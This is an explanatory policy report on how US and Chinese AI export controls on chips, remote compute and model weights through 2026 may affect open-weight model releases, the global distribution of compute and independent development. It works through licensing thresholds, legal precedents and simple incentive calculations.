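# How AI export controls affect open models, the distribution of computing power, and independent development

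## The controls, the terms and the three projections

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how out of the country or sharing them with certain foreigners. For most of their history, these laws covered weapons and civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States applied them to the chips that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, to slow China's military modernization, and in 2026 both the United States and China extended controls to the models themselves. Commentators expect three side effects. Developers may publish fewer of their most capable models on terms that let anyone use them. Countries without much computing power may fall further behind those that have it. Buyers who fear a cutoff may have more reason to build open models of their own. Any of these expectations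 could be wrong. Officials and journalists also use several of the terms loosely, so this section defines them first.

### Training, running and weights

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the model guess the next word across a huge body of text, and after each guess shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This process is called training, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that regulators care about the weights because they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer, alter its behavior with a little more training, and pass on copies. A developer who lacks the weights of a better model can still train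 on its answers, which is called distillation.

Running a model means passing a user's text through its weights to produce a reply. Training and running a model both use compute, or computing power. Training is a very large one-time expense, but the cost of running the model recurs with every user, so weights that are free to download can still be expensive to use. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill at least two terabytes. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 25 H100s just to hold the model.

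The rules often use two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run's size is its total number of FLOP. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US rules' rating of a chip, calculated by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000 (990 × 16). The US rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), crediting TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s.

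The most important threshold for models is 10^26 FLOP, which US and Chinese officials have both used to separate large training runs from very large ones. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, no released Chinese model had crossed that threshold by October 20, 2026, and the largest Chinese runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount.

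### From closed service to open source

The term "open" covers several arrangements that give outsiders very different levels of access to a model. At the closed end of the range, the developer keeps the weights and sells use of the model. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, send text to servers that run the model, and Anthropic can refuse them service, change the model or withdraw it.

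An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the terms of use. For example, the license for Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, bars military and some other uses and requires the largest companies to ask Meta for separate permission. Such terms may not achieve much. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban, and conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than license restrictions do.

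A permissive license imposes few conditions. The MIT license lets anyone use, modify and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar and adds a grant of patent rights. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, carries the MIT license. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that US government evaluators had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

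Even then, outsiders cannot rebuild the model, because they lack the training data and the code. A fully open-source release, as scientists and programmers use the term, includes both. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, met that standard in November 2025 with Olmo 3, publishing the weights, the data, the training code and intermediate versions. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Kimi K3. A model's openness is separate from its capability, and a count of "open models" that combines the four arrangements can rise even as the kind of release a given user needs disappears.

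"License" also has two meanings here. A model license is the developer's terms of use, while an export license is a government's permission to export. Z.ai can grant the whole world an MIT license to a model, but if Chinese officials put a future model on their control list, the company would need an export license, perhaps an automatic one, to lawfully send the weights abroad.

### What a government can control

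A government that wants to keep AI from someone abroad can restrict chips, remote access to chips, model weights, or access to a finished model as a service.

Export rules were designed for physical goods, such as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS issued its chip rules on October 7, 2022 and tightened them a year later, in effect extending license requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy by replacing a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

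Remote access means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, without importing them. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance. As a result, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The November 2026 rule restricts much of this access by requiring export licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of compute to such companies.

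Published model weights can be copied without limit and can't be recalled, so a government can control them only before release. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), but BIS never enforced that control. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), with the science ministry, proposed export licenses for the weights of the largest Chinese models. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

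Access to a model as a service is the easiest of the four to shut off, because the developer runs the servers and can identify its customers, at least by account. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain export licenses before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this the first time the United States applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. That is correct if "applied" means "enforced".

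Services, chips and published weights differ in how far a government can undo what it has allowed. It can cut off a service overnight and restore it three weeks later, as happened with Fable 5. Chips already abroad stay there, though the government can withhold the next generation. It cannot recall published weights. The law can also treat the same model differently depending on how it is supplied. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reads the Chinese draft as leaving model services outside its scope, while a company that licenses the same model's weights to a foreign customer must already register the transaction.

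The table lists the main measures in order. Its entry on the Diffusion Rule's country caps is based on Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The entry on the newest rule is based on the official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and its date comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

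| Date | Measure | What it controls | What became of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | US chip rules | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | BIS tightened them in October 2023 and eased part of the chip controls in January 2026 | Mondaq; BIS |
| January 13, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (US) | Chips worldwide, with caps for most countries; weights of the largest closed models | BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 | Mondaq; BIS |
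| June 12, 2026 | US order on Anthropic's models | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign person | Fable 5 returned on July 1; in July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions | The National Law Review |
| October 16, 2026 | Announcement 48 (China) | 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest models | A draft, open for comment until November 15; exporters had to register from the first day | MOFCOM |
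| November 19, 2026 | Remote-access rule (US) | Chips in foreign data centers that serve companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries; chips bound for five more countries | In force on publication | BIS; Morrison Foerster |

The November rule uses "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" where earlier rules used "AI". President Trump ordered the change for the whole executive branch on September 29, 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order does not alter what the rules cover, so an "SI chip" in a BIS document is an AI chip. Its definition of the new term, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, points to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order also leaves regulations issued before September 29 unchanged, according to the full text in Hindustan Times'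 *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people in every domain.

### Three claims that could turn out false

Each of the three projections needs a quantity, a direction and a period so that evidence can count against it. A claim like "controls will hurt open models" is too vague to test.

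The projection for permissive licensing is that *developers will release fewer frontier models under permissive licenses in 2027 than in 2026.* A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at its date, and "near" needs a cutoff. One workable cutoff uses the lag, the time between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it on a fixed measure. Estimates of the lag depend on the measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI finding of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, while the National Law Review reports that US government evaluators put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. For this projection, an open-weight model counts as frontier if on its release day it matches a closed model that was the best available at some point in the previous twelve months. The count depends on the cutoff, so every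 count has to state the cutoff it uses.

The second projection is that *the share of the world's AI compute located outside the ten best-supplied countries will be smaller at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2025.* This could be true even if compute-poor countries gained many chips in those three years, provided the leaders gained faster. The projection counts compute by location, so a country is compute-rich here if it has enough AI compute on its territory to train or serve large models, and compute-poor if it doesn't. The National Law Review's figure that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the compute used for frontier development is closer to a measure of ownership. A data center in Malaysia that belongs to an American company adds to Malaysia's total by location and to America's by ownership, and if a Chinese company rents it, the people who benefit are in neither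 country.

The third projection is about incentives, which can be measured only indirectly, by counting what developers do in response. Independent open development means building open models without depending on models, chips or services that a government could cut off, and it comes in degrees. The United Arab Emirates' national model, K2 Think, is built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its makers depend on a Chinese model instead of an American one. A team that trains its own weights from scratch on Nvidia chips still depends on American hardware. The projection therefore uses two counts: the developers who, in a given year, release a frontier open-weight model trained from scratch, and those among them who do so without US-designed chips. It is that *both counts will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.* The second is the harder test, since the National Law Review finds that every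 credible national program outside the United States and China still runs on Nvidia hardware.

The projections are that export controls will change the numbers, but the numbers can change as projected for unrelated reasons.

### Trends, causes and the missing comparison

Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license the day after the June order and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. They say none of this was coincidence. The order may well have influenced how the models were advertised, and Z.ai did market its model on borderless access. But the order cannot have prompted the development of GLM-5.2, because training a model of that size takes months and the weights must have existed before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes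 requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent in 2026. For most of that period, no one had yet enforced a control on a model.

They also suggest, more cautiously, that the older chip controls sped up China's progress by forcing its developers to economize. They may be right, but the trend they point to had several causes acting together. Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish weights. ChinaTalk describes openness as the way these latecomers won trust and users abroad, at the cost of revenue. Their prices undercut American ones. They also had less compute than they wanted, which might have made them thriftier or just slower. Isolating the effect of the controls would require knowing how far these companies would have come with free access to the chips, which no record shows.

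The counterfactual is the unobserved outcome that would have occurred without the control. The control's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. This effect can be very different from the change from one year to the next.

Economists often estimate it with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group hit by a rule with the change in a similar group that was not. Take an invented case. Country A starts to require export licenses for large models; country B does not. Developers in A published 20 permissively licensed models in the year before the rule and 14 in the year after. In B the numbers were 16 and 13. A before-and-after comparison blames the rule for the loss of six models. But B lost three with no rule, presumably for reasons that were at work in A as well, such as companies deciding to charge for their best products.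 So:

effect = (14 − 20) − (13 − 16) = −6 + 3 = −3

On this reasoning, A would have published 17 models without the rule, so the rule reduced its output by three. This estimate assumes that A and B would otherwise have moved in parallel, and "parallel" is open to interpretation. If, without the rule, A's output had fallen by the same percentage as B's (about 19 percent) rather than by the same number, A would have published 16.25 models and the effect would be a little over two.

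A worse problem arises when the rule also affects the comparison group. Suppose some customers who could no longer get models from A turned to B, and B's developers published two extra models to serve them. Without the rule, B would have had 11 models, a drop of five. That puts A's counterfactual at 15 and the true effect at one model instead of three. Export controls are unusually prone to this problem because they redirect buyers and chips. Chips denied to one country become available to another, and a customer cut off from an American service looks for a Chinese one.

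The effects of actual controls are hard to measure for several further reasons. Only a handful of companies release frontier models, so one company changing its mind can look like a national trend. Measures also come close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Chinese announcement and the American remote-access rule were only five weeks apart. Some controls are too brief to show up in annual figures. According to the National Law Review's chronology, BIS imposed a license requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed course that July. Companies also respond before a rule takes effect. ChinaTalk points out that Announcement 48 exempts whatever is already public, which gives Chinese developers a reason to release large models while the list is still a draft. If they do, there will be unusually many releases in 2026 and unusually few in 2027, and a simple comparison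 of the two years, including the one proposed above for permissive licenses, will overstate the lasting effect.

Sometimes the rule's wording allows a better comparison. Under the Chinese draft, a model with two trillion parameters needs an export license and one with slightly fewer may not, and ChinaTalk expects that some companies could design their models to stay below the threshold. If many new models had just under two trillion parameters while developers elsewhere kept building larger ones, prices or company strategy would be unlikely explanations.

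## Rules that restrict the release of model weights

China's draft rule is the second attempt by a government to require export licenses for model weights, after a United States rule in January 2025. The two rules treat publication in nearly opposite ways. An export license normally specifies a recipient, a country and a use. A developer who posts weights for download can't specify any of these, so officials can only approve the release for the whole world or refuse it. Even if they never refuse, the requirement makes publishing weights slower and less certain. A developer unwilling to accept this can keep the weights private and sell access to the model as a service. How often developers do this depends largely on what the rule exempts.

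### The American control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of large closed models under BIS category 4E091. According to Mondaq (2025), later training such as fine-tuning counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a license for every destination, and outside a list of close allies BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The rule also covered models made abroad. A developer in Dubai who trained a large closed model on US-controlled chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to another country.

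Published model weights were exempt from these controls. US export rules count software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Mondaq therefore concludes that the exemption covered many open-weight models, depending on their licenses. Weights released under the MIT license clearly qualify. It is less clear whether weights qualify under a license that limits who may use them, as Meta's does.

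A second exemption tied the control on closed models to the strongest open one. BIS excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published model, and it measured power by training operations. In effect:

threshold = max(10^26, operations used to train the largest published model)

If a company of any nationality had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would have stopped that day for a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. It makes little sense to deny foreign buyers a model weaker than one they can download. But the largest open-weight training run Meta had reported by then, for Llama 3.1, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold did not change. Because BIS counted training operations, a very capable open model trained with little compute would not have raised the threshold.

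Another rule exempted closed models built on open ones if the added training stayed under 10 percent of the original training or 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. For example, suppose a company downloaded the largest published model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and privately trained it further with another 1.5 × 10^25. The new model would have been exempt even though it took more operations to train than any published one, because the added training was under a tenth of the original.

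4E091 gave developers a small reason to publish their weights, because a company needed permission to move unpublished weights across a border but not published ones. This incentive never had a chance to work, because BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule, which had not been enforced. ChinaTalk (2026) therefore dates the rescission to May 2025, although the formal removal came in November 2026. Counts of open releases in 2025 or 2026 cannot show an effect of 4E091, except perhaps through companies that planned around a rule they expected to take effect.

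Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have banned exports of all AI models to China, with no exemption for open-source models. Developers would have had to check the identity of everyone who downloaded their weights, which would effectively end open release. Intermediaries could still have passed copies on, as they have done with chips. Just Security recommends assessing each model's risks before release and limiting dangerous models to vetted researchers. This would also reduce permissive releases, but only of models that add abilities people can't already get elsewhere. Federal policy has since moved further from Hawley's idea. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open weights and lets developers choose between open and closed release, according to The Business Times' *随着美国在人工智能领域加大赌注*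 (2026).

### Publication as speech

Opponents of a stricter American rule also argue that publishing code is speech, so the First Amendment bars the government from requiring permission for it in most circumstances. The argument comes from the 1990s, when the United States required export licenses for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post similar programs on his website for a course. Officials told Junger that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a license to export it as an electronic file.

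Both men sued. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts very rarely allow. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the licensing rule, and accepted that the government may regulate what a program does if it has a strong enough interest.

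The First Amendment argument is weaker for weights than for source code. The *Bernstein* panel relied on the fact that people write and read source code, and it did not rule on object code, the translated version that only a machine uses. Weights seem more like object code, because no one writes them and people learn little by reading through them. A defender of the argument can answer that researchers study weights directly to learn how a model works, and that publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. Even if a court agreed, it could still uphold a rule aimed at what the weights do. In 2016 another federal appeals court refused to suspend export rules on computer files for printing gun parts during a lawsuit against the rules, citing national security as a main reason.

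The exemption for published weights kept this question out of court, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives officials a good reason to keep writing such exemptions. But the constitutional argument works only against the US government. Chinese courts do not strike down regulations on constitutional grounds, and developers in China now publish most of the largest open-weight models.

### What China proposed in October 2026

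According to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which cites Reuters, officials from China's Ministry of Commerce spent about a month in the summer of 2026 meeting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign users' access to the best Chinese models, including some open-weight ones. Announcement 48, which followed, is narrower. It controls the transfer of the technology but does not restrict access to the models.

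The announcement proposes additions to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Of the 23 AI entries, Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six outright bans and 17 license requirements. The entry that matters most for open models is in the second group. It covers the weights of large models, together with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and running more efficient. An exporter would need a license if the model meets any one of three tests:

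- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it has "global leading" capability, which a note to the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The last test is the least definite. ChinaTalk reports that a model can rank in the top ten for overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, as measured by mainstream testing organizations or large platforms that the draft does not name. Testing organizations often rank models differently, and a top-ten place on one narrow list seems to be enough. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ranking at the time of export is the one that counts, so a model can become controlled, or stop being controlled, without changing.

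A model of any size can also be controlled because of its training data. Chinese law has a category of "important data", which could harm national security or the economy if leaked, and a stricter category of "core data". The draft would require an export license for a model trained on important data and then offered as a service, and would ban exports of a model trained on core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models that have no more than 0.1 percent important data in their training data and meet further conditions, and another for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the data condition with the size and ranking tests, as if a model had to meet both. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate entries, which would make the controls considerably wider.

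MOFCOM's proposal would narrow the restrictions further by excluding model services and technology already in the public domain, and by introducing automatic licensing for open-source releases of restricted technology. In a question-and-answer statement (2026) published with the announcement, MOFCOM said that automatic licensing would "basically" mean approval on filing.

The automatic license and the public-domain exclusion seem to apply one after the other. When a company first posts a new model, the weights are not yet public, so the release would need a license, which the company would get automatically. Once posted, the weights would be in the public domain and anyone could send them on without a license, so the control would apply only once to each open model. Akin describes the automatic license as available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to publish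 a model that counts as core data, whose export the draft bans.

### What is already in force

The tests, bans and automatic licenses are all part of the draft, and the comment period is over, as Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported in mid-November. China appears not to have issued the final catalogue by early December. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed, though the law firm may have written the article some weeks earlier.

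Only the registration duty is in force, and it lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must enter the transaction in a ministry database. MOFCOM requires this when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets control of it pass to a foreign owner, and in any other case the ministry later specifies. The company must report the recipient, country, intended use and price. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

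None of these items fits a public download very well, since anyone can be the recipient and the download is free. ChinaTalk noticed that the form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be where the ministry expects companies to report open-source releases. That guess gained support on October 22, when an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers known for open models, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. Registration only gives the ministry information, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn against confusing it with an export license. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relayed the report, therefore overstates the result by calling it an approval. However, the main text of the announcement does not explain whether a company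 may go ahead if the ministry objects to what it has registered.

According to ChinaTalk, the ministry had never before attached a registration requirement to a draft of the catalogue. The ministry probably wants to learn what companies export before deciding which exports need a license. If so, the final thresholds could differ from those in the draft.

### Why a permissive model license is no defense

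An MIT license permits only what the copyright holder could otherwise forbid. A company that releases a model under this license must still follow its government's export rules, which it cannot waive. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese manufacturers that build AI models into their products, says that devices containing open weights from DeepSeek or Alibaba must comply separately with the model license and the export rules.

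Under the Chinese draft, the model license could itself trigger the control, because licensing technology for use abroad counts as an export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that this holds even if the Chinese company keeps all of its intellectual property. An MIT license had the opposite effect under the American rule, because its permission to redistribute made the weights "published" and therefore exempt.

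A model released without a required export license can still carry a valid copyright license. Suppose a Chinese company posted a new three-trillion-parameter model under the MIT license without the export license it needed. The company would have broken Chinese law and could face penalties there. A programmer in Brazil who had already downloaded the files would still have the copyright holder's permission to use them, and MOFCOM would have little practical means of stopping her.

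### The tests applied to actual models

Kimi K3 is the clearest case. Guancha's *从DeepSeek到K3* (2026) puts it at nearly three trillion parameters, and Al Wakeel News (2026), an Arabic news site evidently describing the same model, gives about 2.8 trillion. Both figures exceed the two-trillion threshold. K3 falls well short of the training compute threshold, as do even the largest known Chinese training runs. It probably meets the ranking test, though. Guancha reports that at its launch in July K3 led Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on how well they write the visible parts of websites, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. That is a narrow skill, but the draft counts specialized abilities.

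K3 is a restricted model because meeting one test is enough, but the draft exempts its weights, which are already public. The draft still controls everything Moonshot AI has not published, such as its training code and intermediate checkpoints. If a foreign company paid Moonshot to share those, Moonshot would need an export license.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, by contrast, could be covered only through the rankings. If it has 750 billion parameters and its training run was no larger than the largest known Chinese ones, it falls far short of both numerical thresholds. A model of this size might also escape a ranking based on overall performance alone, but the draft also counts global volume of use, where cheap and popular models do well. The Business Times reports that in July 2026 Chinese models handled 58 percent of the text that US companies sent through OpenRouter. With a share that large, some of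 the ten most-used models on the service are almost certainly Chinese, and a mid-sized model could be among them.

| Case | 10^26 FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Top ten | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (about 2.8 trillion parameters) | No | Yes | Probably | Restricted, but the public weights are exempt |
| GLM-5.4 (taken as 750 billion) | No, on the assumption above | No | Depends on the list | Free unless a ranking counts |
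| Largest known Chinese training runs (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | No, a fifth of the way | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Compute alone would not restrict any of them |
| Models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which Alibaba plans | Unknown | Yes | Likely | Restricted from the start |

K3 can pass the size test so easily and miss the compute test by so much because of its likely design. Many Chinese models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. One of the four Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists above two trillion parameters is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and by Alibaba's naming convention that means 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as:

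FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

If, for illustration, the Qwen model were trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), it would need 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, it would need about 4.3 × 10^26, well over the threshold. Chinese developers short of chips have good reason to use the sparse design, so the parameter count is the test that matters for them.

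Chinese training runs could eventually reach 10^26, but they would have to grow fivefold, which takes a little over two doublings. If the largest run doubled every six months from October 2026, it would reach that level around the end of 2027. At one doubling a year, it would do so in early 2029.

### What the tests reward

In a companies' calculation, the relevant comparison is between publishing the weights and only selling the service, which needs no export license. Call the extra value of publishing G, the chance of refusal p, and the cost of the paperwork and delay c. A company that is refused can still sell the service, so applying is worthwhile when:

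(1 − p) × G > c

In a hypothetical case where publishing is worth an extra $10 million and applying for a license costs $1 million, a company that expects refusal half the time still applies, because its expected gain is $5 million. If publishing is worth only $1.5 million more, the expected gain is $750,000, which is less than the cost of applying, so the company keeps the weights private. A license requirement therefore mainly deters companies that were already close to keeping their weights private for other reasons. If approval is automatic and quick, the chance of refusal and the cost of applying are both near zero, so the rule changes almost nothing.

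ChinaTalk expects companies to rush to publish models before the list becomes final. It reports that DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all had models near or above one trillion parameters in October, and that their next ones could reasonably pass two trillion. A company that trusts the promise of automatic approval gains little by hurrying, so a burst of very large releases in late 2026 would suggest that companies do not fully trust it, unless the models were due then anyway.

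A company whose best design is slightly over two trillion parameters gives up little by staying just under that size. Alibaba would give up much more, since it said in September, according to The Straits Times, that it planned models of five to ten trillion. Staying under two trillion also gives less protection as a model improves, because a good enough model will enter some top ten whatever its size.

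The ranking test favors releasing weights immediately over releasing them later. Public leaderboards do not list a model that no one outside the company has tried, so a company that publishes the weights on the first day would arguably never meet the test at the moment of export. A company that sells access to the model for two months before publishing the weights would already have been ranked. The test also gives developers a reason to keep unreleased versions off public leaderboards. Staying off them entirely would be hard, since anyone can test a model they can use, and bad for business, because a high ranking is one of the main ways a little-known company attracts foreign customers.

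A company could respond less visibly by publishing a smaller version. MOFCOM also excluded lightweight models that run on a user's own device, and a developer can make one by distilling its largest model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the ministry hasn't defined the exclusion precisely. But a company could well publish a compact model under the MIT license, offer the large one only as a service, and never apply for an export license. A count of permissively licensed models would show the loss of the large one only if the count were limited to frontier models.

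### A limited control or a switch

Beijing presents the rules as routine and narrow. The ministry said in a question-and-answer statement that it had consulted the main companies in advance, that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export, and that it would remove outdated technologies from the list as the field advanced. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who defended the revision as a way to stop foreigners from acquiring China's most advanced technologies and noted that the United States, the European Union and Japan also have export controls. The quick registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax fit this description, but they are weak evidence because they cover only two companies in the first week, and the news came from a state-linked account that had reason to present the process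 as painless.

Critics object to the power the state acquires, whatever it first intends to do with it. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is leaving the flow of open models alone for now while showing that it could cut it off. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that welcomes the controls, also describes them as leverage against American chip restrictions, which depends on the possibility that Beijing will use them.

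Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, so selling the app's core technology required Chinese approval. Beijing has also blocked a deal without using the catalogue. According to ChinaTalk, Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export license, even if the company had moved abroad.

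How much the draft adds to the state's power is less clear than either side suggests. Mondaq notes that the Foreign Trade Law already lets the ministry, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict a technology that is not in the catalogue, so Beijing could probably have stopped a particular release before October. If the new entries take effect, the ministry could do so through a normal licensing decision, and it would know in advance what each company planned to publish. The safeguard for open models, automatic approval, is weak by comparison because it is a ministry policy that the ministry could end without changing the three tests.

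The ministry has also promised easier terms for members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Members can already download openly released weights, so the promise matters mainly for private transfers to chosen countries. If private transfers became much easier than publication, Chinese developers would have a reason to replace open releases with bilateral deals, and the government would have a say in who received the weights.

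Companies that expected a refusal would never apply, so a year without refusals would not prove the critics wrong. Once the catalogue is final, a better test would be to compare how often Chinese companies publish the weights of models above two trillion parameters and of models just below that size. If the rates are similar, the requirement places little burden on them.

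## How limits on chips and rented computing slow the developers who publish weights

China's draft rule would apply to a finished model, while the American chip rules apply much earlier, to the computing power a developer needs to make one. The American rules do not mention open weights, and officials aim them at Chinese companies. But Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so rules that slow them also delay the release of models that a hospital in Brazil or a university in Kenya could download.

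A Chinese developer that gets fewer chips would train a smaller model, or take longer to train the one it planned. It would then release its next model later, and until then the best model anyone could download would be an older one. But this sequence can stop at any step. The developer may find other chips, or a better design may get more out of the same compute. It may improve an existing model and publish that while the large one is delayed. Downloaders can also switch to another developer.

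One company's delay is a poor guide to what downloaders lose, because another developer may release a comparable model in the meantime. Suppose two developers each release an equally good flagship every six months, three months apart. The newest open model is then a month and a half old on average. If one developer slows to one release a year, the average age rises to only two and a quarter months. If both do, and space their releases evenly, it rises to three months.

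### Chip sales to China since 2022

The October 2022 rules limited a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its standard chips that exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test to one based mainly on processing power, which brought both chips under the controls. According to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers have also needed an export license since November 17, 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Singapore.

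In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the change as closing potential loopholes. The controls made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to build substitutes for Nvidia's products.

BIS has since loosened its limits on some finished chips. In July 2025 it reversed course on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the much stronger H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). A January 2026 rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what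 the seller ships to customers in the United States, so sales of 400,000 H200s to American customers would allow 200,000 to China (Federal Register, 2026). The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the Chinese recipient to screen out unauthorized remote users.

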